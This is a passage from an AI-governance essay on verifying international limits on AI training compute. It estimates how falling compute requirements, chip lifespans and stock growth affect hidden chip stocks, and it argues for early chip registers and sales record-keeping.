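As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same level of ability. Scher and Thiergart used an estimate, published in 2024, that the computation needed falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests of AI ability on a single scale and estimated that it falls about sixfold a year.

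Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations today, which 29,000 H100s could do in 100 days. If the compute required falls sixfold a year, 4,800 chips could train an equally good model in the same time a year from now, and 800 could do it in two years. At the older, threefold rate, it would take 9,700 chips in one year and 3,200 in two.

The site would also become harder to detect and cheaper. The 29,000 chips need about 35 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips do 1.6 times more computation per watt each year. If methods also become six times more efficient each year, the same job would need 3.6 megawatts after one year and 0.4 after two, both below the 10 megawatts at which satellites can reliably find a data center. Enough B200s for the job, at about $37,000 each, would cost roughly $420 million today. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that performance per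 dollar rises 49 percent a year. Combined with the same progress in methods, that would cut the cost to about $5 million in two years, which many companies and some criminal groups could afford.

A register of AI chips might not cover gaming graphics cards, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that training can move to these cards as requirements fall. If a good card has about a sixth of an H100's speed, it would take 4,800 cards to provide 800 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice somebody gathering large numbers of cards, but a few thousand is not a large number for a product that shops sell to the public.

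Counting new chips, by contrast, shrinks the uncounted share of the world's stock. At the earlier figure of 2.5-fold yearly growth, uncounted chips would fall to 40 percent of the stock after one year and 16 percent after two.

The 2.5 figure in *Trends in AI* is the growth rate for the computing power of chips sold each quarter, not for the stock of all existing chips. That stock tripled in 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave 2.6-fold yearly growth for computing capacity in November 2026, which seems to refer to the stock. The 2.5 and 2.6 rates are close because a stock fed by steadily growing sales ends up growing at the same pace as the sales. At the 2.6-fold rate, the old chips' share would fall to 38 percent after one year and 15 percent after two, so confusing sales with stock hardly changes the result.

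A slowdown would change it more. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth is slowing further, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. If the stock grew by only 50 percent a year, uncounted chips would still be 44 percent of the total after two years. If an agreement stopped the production of AI chips, which some proposals allow as a fallback for when monitoring fails, uncounted chips would stay at 100 percent.

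The number of old chips falls much more slowly than their share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, because many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. For its earlier Nvidia series, Epoch AI assumed that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of a year and a half. On that assumption, about 98 percent of new chips would still work after two years, 75 percent after four and 9 percent after seven.

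The five-year average lifespan is a compromise between two very different observations. In a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia processors, each processor averaged 2.9 years between failures. Meta recorded 268 processor faults in 54 days while training a Llama model on 16,384 H100s, which implies an average of about nine years. Some of those faults may have been repairable, so the chips could last longer than either figure suggests. After five years, only 9 percent of a hidden stock would still work if the average lifespan is three years, but nearly all of it would if the average is nine.

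Suppose a state hides 100,000 new H100e on the day that inspectors start recording every new chip:

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncounted chips as a share of the world's stock | 100 percent | 38 percent | 15 percent |
| Hidden H100e still working | 100,000 | nearly 100,000 | 98,000 |
| H100e needed to train the dangerous model in 100 days | 29,000 | 4,800 | 800 |
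| Such models the state could train at once | 3 | 21 | about 120 |

Which row matters depends on what the parties fear. The shrinking share is good news if they worry about a secret project overtaking their own, because developers with more chips can usually build better models with the same methods. It offers little reassurance if they fear anyone building a model above a certain level of danger, because the hidden chips could do about 40 times as much harm after two years, even if inspectors recorded every chip made in that time.

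The agreement could slow the fall in requirements. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into better training methods as well as large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten leave estimating how much research bans could slow the fall to future work. A secret project would also benefit only from improvements it discovered, stole or read about.

### What an early start would still achieve

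In March 2023, counting chips could have ruled out a model as good as today's 10^26-operation one. If training methods have improved threefold a year since then, training such a model in 100 days would have taken about 1.7 million H100e. If they have improved sixfold a year, it would have taken 22 million. These are rough extrapolations, but companies had sold at most a million H100e by then, so no hidden stock could have reached even the lower figure.

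The claim that no window existed is right about an agreement, but the United States and its partners could have started a register to count chips in 2023. They could have done this without asking Beijing, since the factories and the main sellers were in their own countries, but they saw little reason to.

An early register would soon have lost some of its value, because hidden chips keep working after the training methods of their time are replaced. If the March 2023 count had missed 50,000 of a million H100e (5 percent), and 40,000 of those still worked, their owner could use them to train today's 10^26-operation model. By about now, even a register opened at the best moment would be losing its ability to rule out such a run.

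Starting verification sooner reduces the number of chips that a verifier knows only from estimates, though it doesn't slow the improvement in training methods. At the present growth rate, 52 million H100e at the end of 2026 would become about 135 million a year later. A 1 percent error in the estimate would then leave 1.35 million H100e uncounted, instead of 520,000. Each year of delay therefore makes the uncounted stock about 2.6 times larger, unless company records can make up for the missing register.

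The closing-window argument still supports keeping good records now, whether or not a treaty is in sight. Governments could require chip makers, server builders and large buyers to keep every serial number and record every sale. This would cost little compared with the chips, and the countries that host these companies could do it alone. Waiting for a treaty risks losing information permanently, since resellers close, companies go bankrupt and nobody has to keep old invoices forever. If a crisis made rivals willing to admit inspectors, these records would give the inspectors a list of chips to look for.

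That list would help them limit the size of a hidden fleet long after they could no longer rule out a single dangerous training run. The list would stop being useful for new chips once a large share came from factories whose owners kept no records or refused to share them. Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect production to spread that far in the next few years, but Huawei's output is the main figure to track.
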